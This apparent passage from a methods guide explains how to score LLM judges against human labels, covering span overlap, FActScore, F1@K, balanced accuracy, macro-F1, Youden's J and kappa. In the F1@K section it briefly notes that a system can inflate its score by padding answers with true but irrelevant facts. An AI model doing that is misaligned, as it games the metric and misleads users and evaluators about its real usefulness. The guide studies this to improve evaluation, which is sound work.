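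Other researchers state explicitly how much the spans must overlap. Almaghout and colleagues accept a single character. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) requires the overlap to cover at least 80% of the shorter span. A separate test in that paper, using known errors in meaning, compared exact matching with a rule that let the judge's span extend up to three tokens (words or parts of words) beyond the true error on either side. Mistral-Large's F1 rose from 0.34 under exact matching to 0.60 under the looser rule, so many of its apparent failures were differences over where an error began or ended.

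The rule can change which judge scores higher. Thellmann and colleagues compared judges with professional annotations of 225 translated test items. Under the 80% rule, xCOMET-XXL, a model trained to evaluate translations, scored 0.28 and Mistral-Large scored 0.23. When they counted overlapping characters instead, Mistral-Large scored 0.28 and xCOMET-XXL scored 0.26. These differences are small, and GPT-5.2 scored well above both models under either rule.

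The WMT shared task also counts characters. As *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) explains, a character that both sides mark earns full credit if they gave the error the same severity and half credit if they did not. Long spans therefore dominate the score, and a wrong digit in a dose would count for very little next to an awkward sentence. In Google's entry, spans whose text appeared more than once, typically punctuation and short words, made up 22% of all spans but only 5% of the marked characters.

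Averaging by passage can also hide missed errors. Suppose a judge finds the only error in one passage and one of nine errors in another. Its recall is 100% on the first and 11% on the second, so its average recall is 56%, although it found only two of the ten errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) warns that this kind of averaging can overstate the performance of judges with low recall.

Developers also have to check the judge's error positions before scoring. Almaghout and colleagues asked four models to quote each error and give its start and end positions. For every model, at least 80% of the positions pointed to text that differed from the quotation, so the researchers searched for the quoted words instead and used the first match. That match can be in the wrong place if the words occur more than once. Juraska and colleagues examined a set of English–German translations and found that the words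 occurred more than once for 21% of the marked errors. GemSpanEval therefore also quotes some of the surrounding words.

### Why span scoring has no true negatives

A true negative is a unit that the human annotators and the judge both consider free of errors. In the running example, Judge A has 768 of them. Span annotation has no such count, because annotators decide where each unit begins and ends, and they create units only where they see errors. A 20-word sentence contains 210 possible stretches of one or more consecutive words. If neither the annotators nor the judge mark anything in it, we could count 1, 20 or 210 true negatives, depending on whether the unit is a sentence, a word or a span.

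Without true negatives, a developer can calculate precision, recall and F1, but not accuracy, the false-alarm rate or Cohen's kappa. Thellmann and colleagues therefore add up only true positives, false positives and false negatives.

Cutting the text into fixed pieces can create true negatives. *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns each marked span into labels for individual words, which makes it possible to calculate the Matthews correlation coefficient, an agreement measure that uses all four cells of a two-by-two table. But the number of true negatives then depends on the length of the text. Suppose people mark three words in a 20-word translation, and the judge marks two of those words and one other. They agree on 18 of the 20 words, so accuracy is 90%. If the same marks appear in a 200-word translation, accuracy rises to 99%, while F1 stays at 0.67.

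Word labels don't solve the problem of missing content either. The judge in *Rubric-as-Experts* has to copy each faulty span from the translation, and it cannot copy words that the translator left out.

### How FActScore treats irrelevant facts

Researchers who check long answers usually split them into short statements and label each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, call these atomic facts, each of which conveys one piece of information. They had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based system PerplexityAI write biographies of 183 people. Annotators compared each atomic fact with Wikipedia and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". The score of one biography is

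FActScore = supported facts / all facts

and a system's score is the average over the biographies that it did not decline to write.

The published results only make sense if "all facts" in the formula includes irrelevant ones. For InstructGPT, 42.3% of facts were supported and the system declined 0.5% of requests. Dividing 42.3% by the 99.5% of requests it answered gives the published score of 42.5%. The formula alone doesn't make this clear, and the annotation procedure suggests the opposite, since it defines an irrelevant fact as one that should be removed from the biography without checking. The last column below shows approximately what the scores would be without irrelevant facts.

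| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined | Published score | Score without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

PerplexityAI would gain about 14 points, twice as much as either of the other systems. Whether that gain is justified depends on why the facts were irrelevant. Some irrelevant facts follow from an earlier error. One biography wrongly said that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a certain television series, and annotators labelled as irrelevant the further fact that it was a television series. Counting that as another error would penalise the system twice for one mistake.

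In other cases the whole sentence was out of place, as when a biography of John Estes described the American actor William Estes. Dropping those facts would hide a real failure. Annotators found out-of-place sentences in 24.7% of PerplexityAI's biographies, compared with 0.5% for InstructGPT and 1.3% for ChatGPT. Min and colleagues attribute PerplexityAI's higher rate to its copying search results that were barely related to the request.

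"Not supported" is also broader than "incorrect". For *VERISCORE*, a later method for checking long answers, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. Song and colleagues then merged the last two groups into "unsupported". A developer who renamed that group "incorrect" would count 135 claims as false only because the search results didn't settle them.

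Even the number of claims in a text depends on how someone splits it. Song and colleagues found that one method split a remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, that one mistake would make three of the claims wrong. To compare a judge with people claim by claim, a developer therefore has to give both the same list of claims.

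Min and colleagues also built an automatic version of FActScore, which asks a language model "True or False?" about each fact and has no "irrelevant" label. On ChatGPT's biographies, a judge that combined a small LLaMA model with a statistical check estimated a score of 58.7%, almost the same as the human 58.3%, while a judge built on ChatGPT estimated 65.1%. But the ChatGPT judge was better at finding individual unsupported facts, with an F1 of 80.2% against 70.5%. The LLaMA judge made more mistakes, but its false alarms and missed errors largely cancelled out in the total score.

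### SAFE and F1@K

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extends this approach to other subjects. It was published in 2024 with LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. A language model splits an answer into facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and checks whether it is relevant to the question. SAFE drops the irrelevant facts and uses Google searches to label the rest as supported or not supported.

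Song and colleagues found that the relevance check removed claims that should have stayed in. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, left the check out of their method because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined. But they were testing GPT-4o on requests such as "Tell me a bio", and PerplexityAI's biographies show that a system that copies from search results can include much more irrelevant content.

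FActScore measures only precision, so a system can score well by writing very little. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is mostly accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. SAFE's developers added a measure of recall and combined the two as F1@K. If S is the number of supported facts, N the number of facts counted and K a target number of supported facts, then

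precision P = S / N

recall at K, R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

*FactCorrector* (2026) defines S as a count. The *VERISCORE* paper calls S the number of supported claims, but its printed formula for S divides by the number of claims. This must be a misprint, since precision would otherwise divide by the number of claims twice.

Suppose an answer has 6 supported facts, 2 wrong facts and 2 irrelevant ones. If we drop the irrelevant facts, as SAFE does, precision is 6/8 = 0.75. If we count them as errors, as in the human FActScore, it is 6/10 = 0.60. A method without a relevance check counts them as supported if they are true, which gives 8/10 = 0.80.

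| Treatment of the 2 irrelevant facts | Precision | Recall at 8 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Counted as errors | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Counted as supported | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

In the last row, the system improved its score by padding its answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) measures helpfulness separately, so a system can't do well with true statements that don't help the user.

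The choice of K matters as much. With irrelevant facts dropped, the same answer has an F1@K of 0.86 if K is 4 and 0.50 if K is 16. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE's developers based K on the length that people prefer. It reports that GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Song and colleagues instead set K, for each type of task, to the median number of facts in the answers of all the models they tested. Adding models whose answers contain more facts can then lower another model's score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the plain number of supported facts.

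Recall at K measures whether an answer contains enough true facts, whichever facts they are, so no choice of K makes it a test for missing content. Suppose a system answers the Apollo question with "Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Neil Armstrong walked on the surface. The lunar module was called Eagle." All three facts are true, and a relevance check would probably keep the last one because it concerns the mission. With K = 3, precision, recall and F1@K are all 1. But the question asked who walked on the Moon, and the answer leaves out Aldrin, so its recall against the list of required points is 2/3.

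A judge can match human annotators on every "supported" and "not supported" label, and so reproduce their F1@K exactly, without checking for missing facts. Agreement on these labels therefore doesn't show that the judge can detect missing content.

### Excluding, merging or keeping "irrelevant"

How irrelevant content is counted also changes a judge's measured agreement with people. As with a judge that may answer "cannot tell", evaluators can exclude the units, recode them or keep them as a third class. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that each option measures something different about the judge. Unlike "cannot tell", "irrelevant" is a verdict that may be right or wrong.

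Keeping "irrelevant" as its own label leaves Judge A's accuracy at 84.9%.

To exclude irrelevant content, we remove the 60 units that people called irrelevant and the 47 that Judge A called irrelevant. These groups share 33 units, so we remove 74 in total and keep 926. Judge A agrees with people on 768 + 36 + 12 = 816 of the remaining units, or 88.1%. Its accuracy rises because it agreed with people on only 33 of the 74 units we removed.

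To merge "irrelevant" into "incorrect", we add their two rows together and then their two columns. The merged cell contains 33 + 3 + 4 + 12 = 52 units, and accuracy is (768 + 36 + 52) / 1,000 = 85.6%. CRAG merges the two in this way by giving wrong and irrelevant replies the same label. RUMBA accepts unsupported extras, which is closer to merging "irrelevant" into "correct".

| Treatment of "irrelevant" | Accuracy, Judge A | Accuracy, Judge B | Recall on "incorrect", Judge A | Recall on "incorrect", Judge B |
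|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own label | 84.9% | 82.4% | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| Excluded if either side uses it | 88.1% | 86.5% | 33.3% | 78.9% |
| Merged into "incorrect" | 85.6% | 83.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| Merged into "correct" | 88.1% | 86.6% | 30.0% | 75.0% |

Merging "irrelevant" into "incorrect" barely changes accuracy, but it raises Judge A's recall from 30% to 52%, which is misleading. The merged label covers 100 units, of which 60 are irrelevant and 40 are false. Judge A labels 36 of the irrelevant units and 16 of the false ones as either irrelevant or incorrect. It still accepts 22 of the 40 false units as correct, as it did before the merge. Judge B's recall falls from 75% to 72% because it is better at finding false content than irrelevant content. The gap between the judges shrinks from 45 points to 20, so a developer who mainly cares about false statements would underestimate how much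 better Judge B is at finding them.

Another drawback of exclusion is that a judge's labels partly determine which units it is tested on. Judge A is tested on 926 units and Judge B on 911. Four false statements drop out of Judge A's test because it labelled them irrelevant, and a judge that used this label for every uncertain case could remove many of its mistakes from the test. For judges that abstain, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting coverage, the share of items that remain, alongside agreement. Here coverage is 92.6% for Judge A and 91.1% for Judge B.

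A developer who wants to leave out irrelevant content can avoid this by excluding only the 60 units that people labelled irrelevant. Both judges are then scored on the same 940 units, and calling a relevant unit irrelevant counts as a mistake. Accuracy is 86.8% for Judge A and 83.8% for Judge B. The matrix with all four labels is still worth publishing, because readers can merge or exclude labels themselves but can't separate labels that are already merged.

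## Why can a high accuracy hide missed errors, and how is it adjusted?

A label affects accuracy only in proportion to how common it is. We can see this by rewriting accuracy as a weighted average of the recalls:

accuracy = sum over all labels of (share of units with that human label × recall on that label)

For Judge A this is 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.36 + 0.06 × 0.55 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.849. The table shows how many percentage points each label contributes.

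| Human label | Share of units | Recall, Judge A | Points, Judge A | Recall, Judge B | Points, Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 96% | 76.8 | 88% | 70.4 |
| Missing | 10% | 36% | 3.6 | 54% | 5.4 |
| Irrelevant | 6% | 55% | 3.3 | 60% | 3.6 |
| Incorrect | 4% | 30% | 1.2 | 75% | 3.0 |
| Accuracy | | | 84.9 | | 82.4 |

Only 4% of the units are labelled incorrect, so that label can contribute at most four points to accuracy. Judge B's recall on these units is 45 points higher than Judge A's, but this adds only 1.8 points to its accuracy. Judge A's recall on correct units is 8 points higher than Judge B's, which adds 6.4 points.

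Which judge is more accurate therefore depends on the share of units that are faulty. If each judge's recalls and the mix of error types stay the same, Judge A is more accurate when fewer than about 29% of the units are faulty. If half of them were faulty, Judge B's accuracy would be 74% and Judge A's would be 68%.

### Comparison with a judge that always answers "correct"

The simplest check is to compare a judge's accuracy with a baseline, the share of the most common label (80% in the running example). We can express a judge's accuracy as the part of the remaining distance that it covers:

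gain over the baseline = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Judge A's gain is (0.849 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.245 and Judge B's is 0.12. Both gains are much lower than the accuracies, but Judge A's lead has grown. Judge A correctly labelled 81 errors and raised 32 false alarms, so it beats the baseline by 49 units. Judge B correctly labelled 120 errors but raised 96 false alarms, so it beats the baseline by only 24. Comparing the judges with the baseline shows that an accuracy of 84.9% means little here, but one false alarm still cancels one correctly labelled error.

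In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) ran three openly available models on 18 prompts that tested whether they could tell real instructions from, for example, quoted ones. Reynolds labelled the 54 outputs by hand, and an LLM judge labelled them too. On the cause of failure, the judge agreed with Reynolds on 77.8% of the outputs. But 36 outputs had no failure to explain, so always answering "none" would have given a baseline of 66.7%. The judge matched Reynolds on all 36 of those but on only 6 of the other 18. Reynolds later doubted the labels of three of the 18, and without them the count is 4 of 15. On safety risk, the judge's agreement of 72.2% was below the baseline of 79.6%, and it missed all 11 outputs that Reynolds had labelled as risky.

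Reynolds then repeated the test with two more judges, with and without showing the judges the expected behaviour for each prompt. The highest agreement on whether the model had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed was again 77.8%. It came from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that never used the label "partial", which helped it beat the baseline. This judge missed all 11 partial successes but matched 42 of the other 43 outputs.

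The pilot is weak evidence about LLM judges in general, because one person wrote the prompts and supplied all the human labels, and the judges were small models. But the arithmetic would be the same for any judge.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives each label the same weight, however rare it is:

balanced accuracy = sum of the recalls / number of labels

For Judge A this is (0.96 + 0.36 + 0.55 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.54, and for Judge B it is (0.88 + 0.54 + 0.60 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.69, which reverses the order of the judges. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls this measure macro recall and shows that it equals the accuracy a judge would have if every label were equally common. It therefore doesn't change with the label distribution, as long as the recall for each label stays the same.

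A judge that ignores the text gets a balanced accuracy of 1 divided by the number of labels. If it hands out the four labels at random in any proportions, its recall on each label is simply the proportion in which it uses that label. The four recalls add up to 1, so their average is 0.25. Rescaling sets this floor to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1:

rescaled balanced accuracy = (balanced accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), where n is the number of labels

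This gives (0.5425 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.39 for Judge A and 0.59 for Judge B. Opitz shows that Cohen's kappa equals this adjusted score when all labels are equally common.

Among the judges of programming feedback that Jain and colleagues tested, the same adjustment puts Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of the typical lenient judge. The lenient judge's accuracy would be about 91%, compared with about 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.61, compared with 0.69.

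Jain and colleagues call the tendency to accept too much "agreeableness bias", and they found that adding more judges did not remove it. A majority vote of 14 models caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most of the models were lenient in the same way. A rule that rejected a comment if at least four models marked it invalid caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments, for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

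Anyone who reports balanced accuracy should give the formula, because other measures share its name. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the guide to a widely used Python library, defines it as the average recall but lists two alternatives. One averages the lower of precision and recall for each label, which would give Judge A 0.52 and Judge B 0.61. The other takes the recall on each label, averages it with the share of all other units that the judge correctly did not give that label, and then averages the results over the labels. By that definition Judge A scores 0.70 and Judge B 0.79. A reader who compared that 0.70 for Judge A with Judge B's average recall of 0.69 would conclude that the judges were about equally good.

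### Macro-F1

Balanced accuracy contains no precision. Macro-F1 includes it by averaging the F1 scores of the labels, again with equal weights. For a single label,

F1 = 2 × units on which judge and people both used the label / (units people gave the label + units the judge gave the label)

On "incorrect", Judge A has an F1 of 2 × 12 / (40 + 25) = 0.37 and Judge B has 2 × 30 / (40 + 61) = 0.59. Macro-F1, the average F1 over the four labels, is 0.59 for Judge A and 0.65 for Judge B. Judge B's lead is much smaller than in balanced accuracy because its extra false alarms lower its precision on "missing" and "irrelevant".

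Medical benchmarks often check their judges this way. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), physicians and an LLM judge mark whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. The benchmark uses macro-F1 because most criteria may get the same label, which makes accuracy misleading. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also uses macro-F1 and sets a pass mark. Its judge can pass with a macro-F1 no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, which come from comparing each physician with the others. Macro-F1 suits such comparisons because it stays the same if the two raters swap places. Balanced accuracy can change, and here it would be 0.68 instead of 0.54 if Judge A's labels were the standard and the human labels were scored against them.

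The drawback is that macro-F1 changes with the label distribution, because precision does. Suppose the systems improve until only 2% of units are incorrect and 82% are correct, and Judge B treats each kind of unit as before. Its recall on "incorrect" is still 75%, but its precision falls from 49% to 32%, because there are fewer incorrect units to find and slightly more correct ones to flag by mistake. Opitz points out that a developer can calculate precision for a new distribution from the recalls, but cannot calculate the recalls from old precision figures. This is a good reason to publish the recall on every label.

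A second measure is also called macro-F1. It averages precision and recall separately over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the running example it gives nearly the same results as the first (0.60 for Judge A and 0.65 for Judge B), but Opitz cites a proof that the two measures can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz also examined 42 overview papers from SemEval, the series of shared tasks that included the one on student answers, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their measure. One team learned after training its system that the organisers had used the other macro-F1.

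A third variant, weighted F1, multiplies each label's F1 by the label's share of the units. This undoes the adjustment. Judge A scores 0.833 and Judge B 0.829, so Judge A is ahead again.

| Measure | Always "correct" | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gain over the baseline | 0 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
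| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Rescaled balanced accuracy | 0 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Different measures can produce similar rankings. Dzikovska and colleagues scored the systems in their 2013 task by accuracy, macro-F1 and weighted F1, and only a few systems changed rank. The measures disagree most when one judge is lenient and the other strict, as in the running example.

### Weighting each unit

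We can also compute balanced accuracy by weighting each unit by the inverse of its label's share. In the running example, a correct unit gets a weight of 1/0.80 = 1.25, a missing one 10, an irrelevant one 16.7 and an incorrect one 25. Each label's weights then add up to 1,000. Judge A's weighted accuracy is (1.25 × 768 + 10 × 36 + 16.7 × 33 + 25 × 12) / 4,000 = 0.54, the same as its balanced accuracy.

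Unit weights also work in procedures that have no recalls to average. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. They applied it to ratings of how consistent summaries were with their source texts, where the majority label was the top score of 5 for 89% of the summaries. A model that always answered 5 would have an accuracy of 0.89 and would pass the test, because it would tie with the human annotators on nearly every summary. Calderon and colleagues therefore weight each item by the inverse frequency of its majority label, which they determine without the vote of the annotator being compared with the model.

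The price is a less precise result, since a few heavily weighted units now decide much of the score. Calderon and colleagues adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

For the running example, this is 4,000² / 52,917, or about 302, so the 1,000 labelled units give about as much precision as 302 units of equal weight. Judge A's margin of error is about 2 percentage points for accuracy and about 5 for balanced accuracy.

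### Reweighting a sample to the distribution in use

Weights can also correct for a label distribution that the developer has deliberately changed. If a developer builds a test set with 250 units of each human label to represent rare errors well, Judge A's accuracy on it would be about 54%, but this doesn't directly measure how often the judge will be right in use. To estimate that, the developer multiplies the judge's recall for each label by the label's expected share in use and adds up the results. With the shares in the running example, this gives 84.9% again. With 95% correct units, 2% missing, 2% irrelevant and 1% incorrect, it gives 93.3% for Judge A and 86.6% for Judge B.

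Usually, though, a developer can't choose units by their human label, because nobody has labelled them yet, and may be tempted to use the judge's labels instead. Suppose Judge A has labelled 10,000 units in the same proportions as before, flagging 1,260 and accepting 8,740. The developer has people check all the flagged units and a random tenth (874) of the accepted ones. Among the flagged units, people find 180 false statements, 120 of which the judge had labelled "incorrect". Among the 874 accepted units, they find about 22 more.

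A direct count gives a recall of 120 / (180 + 22) = 59%. But each accepted unit in the sample stands for ten, so the 22 false statements stand for 220, and the true recall is 120 / (180 + 220) = 30%. A developer who checks only flagged units can't make this correction, because the sample contains none of the errors that the judge accepted.

### The case for balanced accuracy

Developers often use a judge to compare systems, for example to see whether a new model makes fewer errors than an old one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that this use makes balanced accuracy the right measure for choosing a judge. Most of the group work at Meta. Their argument rests on Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing for cases with two labels, such as "faulty" and "fine":

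J = recall on faulty units − false-alarm rate

Here a faulty unit counts as found if the judge gives it any error label. Judge A flags 94 of the 200 faulty units (47%) and 4% of the correct ones, so its J is 0.43. Judge B flags 68% of the faulty units and 12% of the correct ones, so its J is 0.56. With two labels, balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J.

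Suppose a share x of a system's units is truly faulty. The judge will flag some of those and some of the rest:

share flagged = recall × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x) = false-alarm rate + J × x

When two systems are compared, the false-alarm rate cancels out, and the difference between the shares flagged is the true difference multiplied by J. Suppose 20% of one system's units are faulty and 30% of another's. Judge A flags 12.6% and 16.9%, a gap of 4.3 points instead of the true 10. Judge B flags 23.2% and 28.8%, a gap of 5.6 points.

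A judge's errors can greatly shrink the measured gap between two models. In Jain and colleagues' data, people considered 86.5% of GPT-4's comments valid and 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's, a gap of 8.9 points. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones has a J of 0.21 (0.96 − 0.75) and would measure a gap of about 2 points.

Collot and colleagues describe a safety-testing case in which the judge with the lower J scores better on the usual measures. Of the 1,000 responses sampled, 83 (8.3%) violated a policy.

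| Measure | High-recall judge | High-precision judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated contests. In each one, three judges with random error rates compared five systems, whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. The judge that put the most pairs of systems in the right order counted as the best. They then checked how often choosing a judge by each measure, calculated on a separate labelled sample, would have found the best one. Choosing by balanced accuracy found it 75.2% of the time, by macro-F1 70.7%, by accuracy 67.5% and by the F1 of the violation label 61.7%. Choosing by accuracy also lost twice as much ranking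 quality on average as choosing by balanced accuracy (0.067 against 0.033). The loss from using accuracy more than doubled between the most balanced labelled samples and those where violations were rarest, while the loss from using balanced accuracy rose only slightly.

The simulation supports balanced accuracy, but its judges are not much like real ones. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's recall and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. A developer is more likely to be choosing between decent judges that differ in strictness.

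For that choice, J leaves out something important. With an unlimited number of outputs, any judge with a positive J would rank the systems correctly, provided that its error rates were the same for all of them. The size of J matters only because samples are limited, and in a limited sample random noise matters too. The noise depends on how many outputs the judge flags. For small differences between systems, a judge's ability to detect them is proportional to

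J / √(f × (1 − f)), where f is the share of outputs that the judge flags

Collot and colleagues' other case shows the effect. Of 1,000 responses, 200 show the behaviour being measured. The first judge finds 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, for a J of 0.225. The second finds 40 and raises no false alarms, for a J of 0.20. Collot and colleagues consider the first judge better because its J is higher. But it flags 7% of the responses while the second flags 4%, and the formula gives scores of 0.88 for the first and 1.02 for the second. A developer using the first judge would need about a third more outputs to detect the same small difference. In the safety case, the two judges' scores are almost equal, at 1.55 and 1.53. Balanced accuracy is still a better guide than accuracy when judges differ a lot, but a small lead in balanced accuracy doesn't show that a judge is better at comparing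 systems.

The argument also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every system, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having Mistral Large judge two models' answers to exam questions. On mathematics, the judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but this difference could be due to chance. On biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When J differs this much, no single factor can convert the gap the judge reports between two systems into the true gap, so a developer has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each system.

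### Youden's J with more than two labels

Collot and colleagues extend J to several labels by calculating it for each label against all the others and averaging the results. They state that this average remains linearly related to balanced accuracy, so each could be calculated from the other, but this is only true under a condition most data don't meet.

The recalls don't depend on the label distribution, but the false-alarm rates do. For the label "correct", the false-alarm rate is the share of all faulty units that the judge accepts. For Judge A that is 106 of 200, or 53%. Half of those 200 units have missing content, and Judge A accepts 60% of these but only 40% of irrelevant units, so a different mix of errors would give a different rate.

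If each false-alarm rate gave equal weight to the other labels, the claim would hold. Every mislabelled unit is a false alarm for exactly one other label, so with n labels the false-alarm rates would average (1 − balanced accuracy) / (n − 1). The average J would then be

balanced accuracy − (1 − balanced accuracy) / (n − 1)

which is the rescaled balanced accuracy written differently. For Judge A this is 0.5425 − 0.4575 / 3 = 0.39.

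With the actual label distribution, the average J is 0.398 for Judge A and 0.582 for Judge B, while rescaled balanced accuracy is 0.390 and 0.590. If half of the units were missing content and only 40% were correct, with the other shares unchanged, Judge A's average J would fall to 0.384, but its balanced accuracy would stay the same. These differences are small, but the main reason to prefer J was its independence from the label distribution. With several labels, only balanced accuracy and its rescaled version have that property.

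### Equal weights are a choice too

Balanced accuracy gives each label equal weight, so a unit with a rare label counts for more than a unit with a common one. In the running example, one incorrect unit counts as much as 20 correct ones, because there are 20 times as many correct units. If a judge found one more incorrect unit but also raised 20 more false alarms, its balanced accuracy would not change. About 13 false alarms would offset finding one more irrelevant unit, and about 8 would offset finding one more missing unit. Under accuracy, one false alarm offsets finding one more error of any type.

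These weights depend only on how common the labels are. False statements get the highest weight here because they are the rarest error, but irrelevant remarks would get a higher weight if they were rarer. A developer who considers false statements more harmful should choose weights that reflect that harm.

Balanced accuracy also depends on how finely the scheme divides the errors. If we merge the three error labels into one, Judge A's balanced accuracy rises from 0.54 to 0.72 and Judge B's from 0.69 to 0.78. Errors make up three quarters of the score with four labels, but only half with two. Splitting "missing" into two labels would give omissions more weight, even if nobody had decided that they matter more.

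Balanced accuracy, which averages the recalls, can also hide one very low recall. The Mistral judge that never answered "partial" had a recall of 0 on that label, but its balanced accuracy could still have been up to 0.66. When a judge has to do well on every label, Opitz suggests using the geometric mean of the recalls, which is the nth root of the product of the n recalls. The geometric mean is 0.49 for Judge A, 0.68 for Judge B and 0 for the Mistral judge.

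### How many rare errors are needed

A recall estimated from few units is imprecise. Judge A found 12 of the 40 "incorrect" units, a recall of 30%. The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 45%, using Wilson's method, which suits small counts. Judge B's recall of 75% has an interval of about 60% to 86%. The intervals don't overlap, so 40 units are enough to conclude that Judge B finds more false statements, but too few to tell whether Judge A finds a fifth of them or nearly half.

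Published studies sometimes rely on even fewer. In one batch of conversations examined in *Catching One in Five*, human reviewers found 9 recurring problems, and the automatic check had caught 2 of them, a recall of 22% with an interval from 6% to 55%. In another batch, the check caught none of 23 defects, which is compatible with a true recall of up to 14%.

A label with very few examples can have a large effect on a score averaged over labels. In Reynolds's data on the causes of failure, 36 outputs had the label "none", 17 had "capability failure" and one had "policy ambiguity". The judge got the last one wrong, and its balanced accuracy over the three labels was 0.45. Getting that one output right would have raised the score to 0.78. Dzikovska and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the "non-domain" label out of the macro-average for SciEntsBank, where it had only 23 examples. That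 made the average more stable, but it then did not measure how well a system recognised such answers.

Developers can work out in advance how many units to label. To measure a label's recall to within 10 percentage points, if it is near 30%, they need about 80 units with that label, and to measure it to within 5 points they need about 320. If only 4% of units are incorrect, they would have to label about 2,000 or 8,000 randomly chosen units to find that many. Collot and colleagues found in a simulation that labelling more than 1,000 to 2,000 examples brought little further benefit, but their task was to pick the best of three very different judges, which takes fewer labelled examples than measuring recall on a rare label.

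These numbers are calculated as if the units were independent. Reynolds's 54 outputs came from only 18 prompts, and a judge that misreads a prompt may well mislabel all three models' outputs for it. Reynolds therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. If the 40 false statements in the running example came from just ten answers, the correct interval for Judge A would probably be wider than 18% to 45%.

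People can find errors with little effort by checking more of the units that the judge flagged, but this doesn't make the recall estimate much more certain. Most of the uncertainty comes from the accepted units, where false statements are rare. Only about 2.5% of the units that Judge A accepts are incorrect, so people would have to read about 4,000 of them to find 100 false statements that it missed.

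## What do kappa and other chance-corrected measures add?

If people and a judge both call most units correct, they will often agree even if the judge ignores the text. Cohen's kappa and several related coefficients subtract this chance agreement and divide by the most that could remain:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected coefficients are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They differ only in how they define chance, but when most units have the same label, the choice of definition can change which judge scores higher.

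### Cohen's kappa, step by step

For kappa, chance means that each rater hands out labels at random but keeps their own label frequencies. People called 80% of the units correct and Judge A called 87.4% correct, so by chance they would both choose "correct" on 0.80 × 0.874 = 69.9% of units. Adding up all the labels gives

chance agreement = sum over all labels of (human share × judge share)

For Judge A, the agreement expected by chance is 0.80 × 0.874 + 0.10 × 0.054 + 0.06 × 0.047 + 0.04 × 0.025 = 0.708, so kappa is (0.849 − 0.708) / (1 − 0.708) = 0.48.

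Judge B's expected chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.768 + 0.10 × 0.106 + 0.06 × 0.065 + 0.04 × 0.061 = 0.631, so its kappa is (0.824 − 0.631) / (1 − 0.631) = 0.52.

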